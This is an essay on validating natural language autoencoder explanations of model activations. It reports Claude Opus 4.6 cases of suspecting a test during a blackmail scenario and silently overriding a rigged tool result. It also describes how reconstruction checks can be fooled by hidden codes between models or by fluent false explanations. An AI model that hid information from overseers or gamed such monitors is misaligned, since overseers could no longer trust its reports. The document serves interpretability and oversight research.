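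To test the idea, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into activations, and the difference between the two, Δ, gave the direction of the edit. They then added this direction to the real activation h at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength of the push. This is called *steering*. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

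The experiment shows that the direction affects the rhyme, but not that the model had a plan. Both new endings were words in the edited text, so the steering may simply have made those words more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge for "mouse". A stricter test, which replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. The same test consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The test might therefore have failed on Opus only because the NLA was reading the wrong layer.

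Another of their experiments partly addresses the worry about promoting words. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did, even though the edit hadn't replaced any number or the word "even".

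This is better evidence that the NLA had described something the model used. Still, the idea of a penalty might have made the model more obedient in general, and an obedient model would give the odd number the user asked for. One could test this by asking for any number at all. A model that believes even numbers are penalised should still prefer odd ones, but an obedient model would have no reason to. (The behaviour is also fragile. It depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment seems not to replicate on the public version of the model.)

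Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two interventions to check the NLA's reports that a model suspects it is being tested. First, they steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Steering towards the announcement increased reports of suspicion on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away reduced them. Second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Reports of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

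These experiments show that the NLA's reports depend on something connected with tests. They don't show that the suspicion affected what the model did, and most of them measure averages over many transcripts. Checking the blackmail report would still require experiments on its own transcript.

### Outside evidence and proof

The Russian replies are the clearest case in which researchers confirmed an explanation with evidence that didn't come from the NLA. For one English prompt that produced a Russian reply, the NLA's text referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. To test whether that word had triggered the switch, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They also examined replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. For each language, the NLA's text mentioned the right one well before the model used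 it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't just prone to mentioning languages.

Researchers later found translated prompts in the training data, paired with replies in the original language, which makes faulty data a very plausible cause of the Russian replies. Retraining the model without those examples would test this more directly. The examples are weaker support for the NLA's more specific explanation that the model believed the user was really a Russian speaker. Training on them could also have taught the model to answer in Russian whenever English sounds translated, without any belief about the user.

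It's also unclear how much the NLA contributed. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each one ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine of its ten attempts. Opus 4.5 put it first in three and among its first three guesses in six. The people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have made it easier to guess. The NLA's contribution matters when deciding whether to count the case as a success in its track record, but it hardly matters when judging the explanation on its own evidence, since good evidence for a hypothesis counts whoever thought of it.

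In the third case, the evidence came from another interpretability method. Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's text, the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that answer instead of using the tool's. The text also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer.

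Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this account with an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, so it had computed the answer in advance. When it wrote its reply, it drew on both this answer and, less strongly, the tool's result. The NLA was right about where 491 came from but oversimplified how the model used the tool's 492.

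The graph doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, because deception appears so late in the NLA's explanations. A model that decided to hide the discrepancy at the last moment would produce the same evidence. The graph also isn't fully independent of the NLA, since both describe the same network's activations, and a person or another explainer has to interpret the graph's features.

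All of these checks test only some inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ sequences (almost 17 million) gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 0.9992. The researchers had worked out that the models attend mostly to larger numbers and copy them. Using part of this explanation, they proved an average accuracy of at least 0.953 with about four million times less computation. Using more of it shortened the proof further but lowered the bound to 0.702. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a model's causal mechanism. The main obstacle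 is that a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases compound from one part of the network to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive the proofs automatically from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but the resulting bounds are not useful for a whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for narrower guarantees about a transformer's attention for all inputs close to a given one. Nobody yet has the formal definition of suspicion that a proof about the blackmail report would need.

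### Why a passed check can leave the explanation wrong

A check supports an explanation only to the extent that other explanations would have failed it. The same evidence can fit several incompatible hypotheses, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. For example, the result of the steering experiment with the mouse fits both a planned rhyme and a general push towards certain words.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue on philosophical grounds that explanations derived from methods for interpreting AI must be testable to yield scientific understanding. Scientists value understanding partly because it helps them act. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure scurvy, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century after the British navy began to issue them, and no one understood why. Sailors had been getting boiled juice, juice stored in copper,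 or West Indian limes. Identifying vitamin C as the active ingredient let scientists explain the failures and produce a reliable remedy. An explanation can give people this kind of control only if it is credible, and Boge and Mosig hold that it becomes credible partly by making predictions that could turn out false.

To be checked in these ways, an explanation has to be precise enough that people can say in advance what would count against it. "The model is processing a complex situation" is too vague. Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where an inventive person can always think of some use for a trait. They propose testing each story against further data, which is very close to relying on case-by-case evidence. But they are mainly concerned with explanations of the world that scientists reach through AI models, and with understanding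 rather than justified belief. A reliabilist could accept their whole argument and still say that an auditor is justified in believing an untested report, even if she doesn't yet understand the model.

They adopt a measure from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence e, given background knowledge B:

explanatory power = [P(H | e, B) − P(H | not e, B)] / [P(H | e, B) + P(H | not e, B)]

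The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that e is irrelevant to H. In a good test, H would explain the evidence well if it appeared, and H's rival would explain its absence well. Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water, which a vital force in the pollen could have explained. He then tried particles of lifeless material, and they jittered too, which ruled out the vital force.

The same reasoning applies to the blackmail report. Suppose a researcher considers only two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 50%. Under the first, Opus 4.6 really suspected a test. Under the second, the NLA recovered a story that looked staged and itself inferred the suspicion. She makes the scenario more realistic, and the reports of suspicion fade. If this result was 90% likely under the first hypothesis and 80% likely under the second, it raises the probability of real suspicion only to 53%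 (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)), and the first hypothesis has an explanatory power of about 0.23.

She could instead ask the model to proofread the original, staged story. The story would look just as staged, but the model would no longer face a decision about Kyle. If the report had a 90% chance of disappearing on the first hypothesis but only 10% on the second, and it does disappear, the probability of real suspicion rises to 90% and the explanatory power is 0.8. These numbers are invented, and a suspicious model might take the proofreading for a test too. Even so, one experiment that distinguishes a hypothesis from its closest rival can be more informative than many that both would pass.

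### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can run such experiments on every explanation. A simple rule is to check an explanation when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the explanation is wrong, d is the share of such errors that the check would catch, L is the loss from acting on a wrong explanation, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent. Karvonen and colleagues put their prompt-editing investigations at about $1 to $2 each, not counting the cost of running the target model, so some checks are now fairly cheap. The other amounts in the table are invented.

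| | Feature label in a browsing tool | Report of hidden suspicion before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from an error (L) | $2 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | $0.20 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $2 | $5,000 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The report is less likely to be wrong than the label, but it is still worth checking. The check would stop being worthwhile only if p, the probability that the report is wrong, fell below 1%. By the 3/n bound, showing an error rate that low takes about 300 independent known-answer cases with no mistakes.

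The rule also shows why an easy check isn't necessarily useful. Running the same NLA again takes almost no effort, but if it repeats its mistakes, d is close to zero and the second answer is worthless however high the stakes. Similarly, a reconstruction test, which checks whether an activation can be rebuilt from the text, is useful only to the extent that false claims make the reconstruction worse.

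A check can also reject a true explanation. If it does so with probability f, and each rejection costs M, the saving must exceed c + (1 − p) × f × M. Suppose the check on the suspicion report wrongly rejects 20% of true reports, and each rejection causes $100,000 of unnecessary work. That adds $18,000 to the cost of the check, for a total of $23,000. This is still below the expected saving of $50,000, but in less extreme cases an unreliable check can do more harm than good.

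Correlated errors can make checks worthwhile even when each explanation matters little. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 labels, each of which would cost it $1 if wrong. There is a 5% chance that a software fault has made half of them wrong, and otherwise they are all correct. A check costs $2 and detects a wrong label half the time, so checking one label to correct only that label saves about one cent on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1). But if the fault exists, ten random checks would reveal it about 94% of the time. Those checks cost $20 and save about $24 on average, if finding the fault lets the laboratory avoid the whole $500 loss.

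Philosophers of science discuss this kind of trade-off as *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide how to act. A laboratory can do this for a single report, but it still has to decide whether to release its model.

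Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extends the argument to choices made earlier in a study, such as how to classify borderline slides of rat livers in research on the chemical dioxin. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar choice when they flagged a transcript if even one of 50 explanations indicated suspicion. Requiring three would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real suspicion. The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on whose losses are counted. The laboratory pays for the checks, while the public may bear most of the loss from a dangerous release, so a laboratory that considered only its own losses would check too little.

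### Random spot checks

The cost rule already combines track records with case-by-case evidence. The researcher needs the explainer's record to estimate p and the check's record to estimate d, and she can use the result to decide when to look for evidence about a particular explanation.

Random spot checks combine track records and case-by-case evidence in another way. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 explanations, picks 200 at random after the explainer has written them, investigates each one properly, and finds that 190 are right. The laboratory then has case-by-case evidence for those 190 and a track record of 95%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 97%, for the 9,800 it didn't check. Because the sample comes from the same population as the unchecked explanations, the laboratory doesn't have to argue that planted cases resemble real ones. It still has to trust its investigators, whose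 errors would distort the figure.

About 490 of the unchecked explanations are probably wrong, and the spot checks don't show which ones. Spot checks are also likely to miss rare catastrophic mistakes. If ten of the 10,000 explanations contain such a mistake, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including any of those ten.

It would be better to check every explanation that could change an important decision, such as the report about Kyle, and use the rest of the budget to check a random sample of the others. The success rate from that sample would then apply only to the group it was drawn from, not to reports of hidden suspicion.

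## Rebuilding the activation as a built-in check

Editing prompts and searching training data take extra work for every explanation. An NLA has a built-in check, because anyone who has the real activation can measure how closely the reconstructor rebuilds it from the text. This check requires no known answer or judge, so a laboratory could score everything its NLA writes with little effort. If a good score were evidence that the text is true, the scores could provide case-by-case evidence for millions of explanations.

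### How the two halves learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves from copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation h takes the place of one token in that prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a simple linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess, ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

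L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If guessing the mean every time gives an average error of 0.8 and the NLA's average error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

Plain copies of the target model can't do this because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training for both halves. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's answer when it receives the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's answer. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its answers are guesses about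 the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the explanations with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor continues to train on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote after the initial supervised training. The NLAs for Claude models finished with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this stage compares the sentences in an explanation with the text they describe or with known facts about the target model.

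### What a good score would have to mean

Suppose activations can only point right, left, up or down, and a verbalizer writes "left" whenever the activation points right and "right" whenever it points left. The reconstructor trains on these pairs, so it learns to turn "left" into an activation that points right. The FVE is a perfect 1 even though every description of a horizontal activation is false.

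Such a neat swap is unlikely because training starts with supervision. But the example shows that a good score supports the text only if the reconstructor interprets words in their ordinary sense and a false claim makes the reconstruction worse than a true one does.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that claims about what an activation does can easily fail the second condition. They imagine an explanation that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector, in which case the score would be the same whether the claim about softening bad news was true, false or missing. If the claim does affect the score, it does so because its wording moves the rebuilt vector closer to the real one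 or further away. An intervention on the state could distinguish the true version of the claim from the false one.

### Tests for a hidden code

Two models that train together might develop a private code, in which word choice or punctuation carries information that a human reader can't see. This *steganography* is a real risk here, because some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues without the supervised start produced garbled text while the FVE went up.

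To look for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers changed the explanations without changing their meaning and measured the FVE again. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code that depended on exact English words would be unlikely to survive the translation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for one released NLA, for Qwen2.5-7B. The median paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, which is unsurprising because word order matters in plain English too. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than a quarter of that distance, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

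These results are about particular NLAs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that models can pass a reconstruction test by using private codes or conveying only the gist, and that training aimed at the test led to collapse or new ways of gaming it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also expect enough further training to produce a hidden code.

The NLAs tested so far seem to use mostly ordinary English, but claims in ordinary English can be false, and they stay false when translated into French. More worryingly, the FVE fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had contradictory claims removed from the explanations. They regard the fall as expected, because the rewrite removes information. However, two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the information the reconstructor was using may well have come from false sentences.

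### Whether false claims lower the score

The most direct evidence for the built-in check comes from deleting claims one at a time. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing those related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

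Šekrst and Geld think that even this overstates the reconstructor's ability. They argue that if the score measured truth, false claims should score equally badly whether or not they were close to the subject. They think the reconstructor responds to closeness instead, and that true claims about a text are on average the closest. This explanation fits the data at least as well. If it is right, the check is least useful against the most dangerous kind of error, a false claim that is very close to the truth.

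*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests errors of this kind. It checks which of two explanations lets the reconstructor rebuild the real activation more accurately. The NLA's own explanation gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. A second model then changed one claim in each explanation. In one case, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and left the other eight claims unchanged. The original gave a better reconstruction than the altered version only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have been no better than chance at telling them apart.

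Changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Substituting an explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

The experiment could make the reconstructor look worse than it is, because it assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that more than 90% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In many of the comparisons, the rewrite may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, which would give even a perfect judge of truth no reason to prefer the original. A better test would start from confirmed claims. Still, changing a claim had such a tiny effect that the reconstructor is unlikely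 to reliably catch a single false one.

### An NLA that learned from false statements

If reconstruction depended on true sentences, an NLA that started with false ones should either reconstruct badly or learn to write true ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code.

The researchers first tested whether an NLA simply keeps whatever it learns in the supervised start. In one run, every summary from Claude ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, as the Roman senator Cato did. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 steps. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The check removes material unrelated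 to the activation because explanations have a length limit, and words that don't help rebuild the activation take up space that other words could use.

For the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to the text. When the text was an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims in the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts.

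| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the supervised stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that was first taught to write falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still false or implausible. The normal NLA became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. An auditor who saw only the two final reconstruction scores could not tell that one of the NLAs had been taught to write falsehoods.

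In the false statements, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. According to *some observations about nla explanations*, the final paragraph of an open-model NLA's explanation, which describes the last token, seems to matter most for reconstruction. An NLA that the researchers trained on the final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. If most of the score depends on the last token, the score hardly tests the rest of the explanation, where claims about the topic or the model's suspicions are likely to appear.

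The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own setup. Even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The result therefore shows only that an NLA can have a high FVE while writing mostly falsehoods, not that the Opus NLA does so.

### More information and more confabulation

Lek and colleagues followed the same training process on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A confabulation index rose along with FVE on all three, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

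Only half of the index measures the share of claims that the text doesn't support. The other half measures the number of writing defects, and both are relative to their levels after the supervised start. Each correlation comes from successive stages of a single training run, where any two things that increase will correlate. So the figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, but they do rule out using a rising FVE as a sign that the explanations are becoming more truthful.

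The explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge who lent the book. The judge saw either the explanation of the right text or the explanation of its twin. At the start of training, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the twin's explanation did. Within a few hundred steps, this had grown to between three and eleven times. (Most of the growth came from the twin's explanation becoming more misleading. The right explanation helped the judge only a little more than before.)

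A false sentence can still be informative. In the example of the singer, the real surname was Grizzell, and the NLA's invented names included "Gellell" and "Ellzell", which resemble it too closely to be a coincidence. The activation probably encoded part of the spelling, and the verbalizer turned it into names that a reconstructor can use even though a reader shouldn't believe them.

On the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. That is better than a rise but still a problem for the built-in check, because if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should gradually replace the false ones. The difference between Claude and the open models could come from more capable verbalizers or from the different reinforcement learning algorithm, and nobody has separated the two.

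### What squared error cannot reward

The training objective also ignores some true information. Lek and colleagues show this for activations and reconstructions that both have length 1, as they do in their NLAs. For a given explanation z, let μ be the average of all the activations that could have led to z. The expected error of a guess u is then

E[‖H − u‖² | z] = 1 + 1 − 2u·μ = 2 − 2u·μ

The best guess points in the same direction as μ, the average of the possible activations, and its error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Two explanations that leave the same average therefore get the same score, even if one narrows down the possibilities much further.

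Suppose again that the four directions are equally likely. With no explanation, their average is zero and the best possible error is 2. If the verbalizer correctly writes "horizontal", that rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right still cancel, so the average is still zero. A reconstructor that guesses the rightward direction has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which again averages 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

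*Flow-NLA*, which Lek and colleagues propose as a remedy, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and asks it to remove the noise:

x = a·H + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation remains. Suppose the real activation points right, but the noisy copy lies almost midway between right and up. At the noise level in Lek and colleagues' illustration, the noisy copy alone gives "right" a probability of about 51%. Adding the word "horizontal", which rules out up, raises that probability to more than 95%. The explanation improves the reconstruction, so it receives a reward. Summed over many noise levels, the reward for "horizontal" is about log 2, or one bit, which is the information gained by narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

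The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained in the usual way. The last column again shows how often a judge picked the true continuation using only the explanation.

| Target model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 83.7% | 1.63 | 97.6% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 96.6% |
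| Gemma-3-12B | Usual | 77.8% | 1.38 | 96.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual | 81.3% | 1.50 | 96.0% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA confabulates less and is about as useful. Lek and colleagues caution that the new objective may not be the only cause, because the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Most of the claims are still unsupported. The objective doesn't prevent this, because the new reward measures more of the information in the text but not whether the text is true. A verbalizer that swapped "left" and "right" would do just as well under Flow-NLA, as long as the reconstructor learned the swap.

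*Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead trains the target model to represent chosen content in a form that a probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, can read. An auditor can then check the verbalizer's claims against the probe. In a small artificial setting, this raised the share of the chosen content that the auditor could check from 37% to 100%. But someone has to choose the content in advance and retrain the model, so the method can't check a surprising report about a model that already exists.

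### From claims about the text to claims about the model

A good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains information about this particular activation. This rules out a verbalizer that ignores its input and writes the same plausible explanation for every activation, but it does not show that the explanation's sentences are true.

Nearly all the evidence of false claims concerns claims about the input, so it also doesn't prove that NLAs are wrong about models' hidden computation. Lek and colleagues' judge excluded claims about hidden computation, and the deletion experiment covered only claims about the text.

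A claim can be false of the text but true of the activation. A model that reads about Korean historical records may well represent the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the best-known example, before the text mentions it. If the NLA then said that the passage refers to these annals, it would be wrong about the passage but would give a fair clue to what the model represented. A claim can also be true of the text without being true of the activation, because an activation need not encode every detail of the input and the verbalizer may guess a missing detail correctly.

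Frequent errors about the text are still a reason for caution, because the same verbalizer, trained with the same reward, writes both kinds of claim.

For the blackmail report, an auditor could delete the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it did, the sentence would contain some information about the activation, but that might be only because the activation encodes a contrived story. The auditor could therefore replace the sentence with one saying that the story is contrived and that the model believes it is real. If the two versions rebuilt the activation equally well, the built-in check could not show whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. That result is likely, because changing "trademark" to "copyright" made so little difference.

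## Whether an explainer is a witness or an instrument

If the reconstruction score cannot show whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, the researcher still has to decide whether to believe the NLA's statement that it did. People face the same decision whenever someone tells them something they can't check, and philosophers discuss it under the name *testimony*. Their answers apply to explainers only in part, because a witness can lie, and an explainer may be more like a thermometer, which can be wrong but can't lie.

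### Why people believe what others tell them

David Hume thought that people trust testimony because they have learned from experience that it usually matches the facts. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he added that less likely events require stronger testimony. This is essentially the track-record ground, with a correction for rare states. Philosophers call the view *reductionism*, since it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary inference from experience.

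Thomas Reid defended the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Small children believe what adults tell them long before they can check whether adults are reliable. Reid concluded that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe. Tyler Burge defended a similar view in 1993. As Goldman explains in *Experts* (2001), Burge thinks a person needs no evidence that a speaker is reliable and may accept whatever the speaker intelligibly presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

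Under this default, we could believe an explainer without a track record or evidence. In practice it permits little, because the NLA's many false claims about names and details are a strong reason for doubt. Reid's argument also fits an NLA poorly, because he pairs the tendency to believe with a tendency to tell the truth, and an NLA's training doesn't reward truth.

Elizabeth Fricker rejects the default in *Against Gullibility* (1994), arguing that the hearer has to assess whether this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, though not whether testimony in general is reliable. This *local reductionism* resembles the case-by-case ground, except that it requires evidence about the speaker, which isn't yet evidence for what she says. In an example of Goldman's, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear a man describe the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and find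 him blindfolded, you should stop believing him. If you find him watching the road, he is more credible, but you would have seen the same thing whether the last car was red, as he said, or blue.

For the blackmail report, the equivalent check would be to confirm that the software gave the NLA the right activation from the right layer. A failure would discredit the report, but a pass would be just as likely if Opus 4.6 had suspected nothing. Such checks show whether the explainer's record applies to this case. A speaker's hesitation can also help show whether a particular statement is true, if she hesitates more often when she is wrong. Agreement between an oracle's samples worked this way for secret words.

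Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), bases testimony on responsibility. A speaker who tells you something assures you that it is true, and accepting that assurance is different from treating her words as a clue. Nobody gives this assurance for the blackmail report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise scepticism about individual factual claims in NLA explanations.

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) focuses on the statement rather than the speaker. A teacher who believes in creationism can teach evolution accurately, and her pupils learn something she doesn't believe. Lackey requires that the statements be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept them. I think this view suits explainers best, since nobody has to decide what an NLA believes. But it still requires measuring how often an explainer's statements are true.

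### What a layperson can check about an expert

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people often have to rely on experts whose reasons they can't assess. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence alone. He calls a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good.

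Goldman considers five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records. Explainers' arguments are of little use. An NLA cannot answer questions, and an oracle's defence of its answer would come from the same process as the answer. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect polish rather than knowledge. Language models are fluent even when they are wrong.

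Agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they are somewhat independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his credibility. Similarly, two NLAs that both started from Claude's guesses about the same texts could share mistakes.

To use an expert's track record, a layperson needs some way to tell whether the expert was right. Goldman argues that she sometimes has one, because a statement can change from *esoteric*, meaning that a layperson can't assess its truth, to *exoteric*, meaning that she can. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse for a distant date, ordinary people can't tell whether the prediction is right, but on the day they can check by looking up. Enough successes of this kind give them a reason to believe the astronomer about things they will never observe.

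Some of an explainer's claims can later be checked in this way. The NLA's text mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of its couplet, with the rhyme "rabbit", and it mentioned Russian before the model replied in Russian. But the rhyme was much easier to guess than the date of an eclipse, since many people who read about a carrot and the words "grab it" would guess "rabbit". A correct prediction supports trusting an explainer only if the preceding text alone would not have suggested it.

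People can observe a predicted eclipse, but they can never observe whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. If the model later wrote that it had, that would be another report, and the suspicion might have arisen only during the writing. To trust the NLA's explanations about suspicion because its explanations about rhymes were right, researchers also have to assume that it reads both in the same way. People who trust an astronomer have better grounds for the comparable assumption, because one theory of gravity covers both eclipses and bodies that nobody will ever see.

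### Whether a machine can testify

*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) reports that most philosophers hold that only people testify. Fricker doesn't count thermometers or tree rings as testifying, and she calls automated station announcements "fake testimony". She still thinks people can rely on these announcements after learning that a machine produced them. Sanford Goldberg argues that your reliance on a thermometer is only as good as your own grounds for it, such as its observed track record, whereas your justification for believing a person depends partly on how well she formed her own belief.

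Ernest Sosa treats testimony and instruments alike, because both can indicate the truth with law-like regularity. Freiman and Miller object that people say too many false things for this to be right. They add that instruments aren't reliable on their own, since even atomic clocks need people to compare and adjust them.

Their own proposal is *quasi-testimony*, which a machine produces if people designed its output to resemble testimony and conform to similar norms. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) proposes three conditions for *AI-testimony*: the output states a proposition, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it seems to the hearer like something a human would say. An NLA's text arguably meets all three, but so does the text of a chatbot that makes everything up. The label *AI-testimony* therefore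 gives no reason to believe the blackmail report.

Responsibility is harder to assign. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of a speaker who takes responsibility. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. The auditor who relies on the blackmail report could accept that responsibility. Signing off on the report might make her check it more carefully, but it wouldn't by itself make the report more likely to be true.

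The choice between witness and instrument does affect what people look for when they rely on an explainer.

| | Witness | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **What a false report could be** | A lie or an honest mistake | A malfunction, or use outside the instrument's range |
| **What to check beforehand** | Competence and reasons to mislead | Calibration and maintenance |
| **Who answers for the error** | The witness | The people who built, tested or used the instrument |
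| **What to do after an error** | Perhaps distrust the witness on other subjects too | Recalibrate the instrument or restrict its use |

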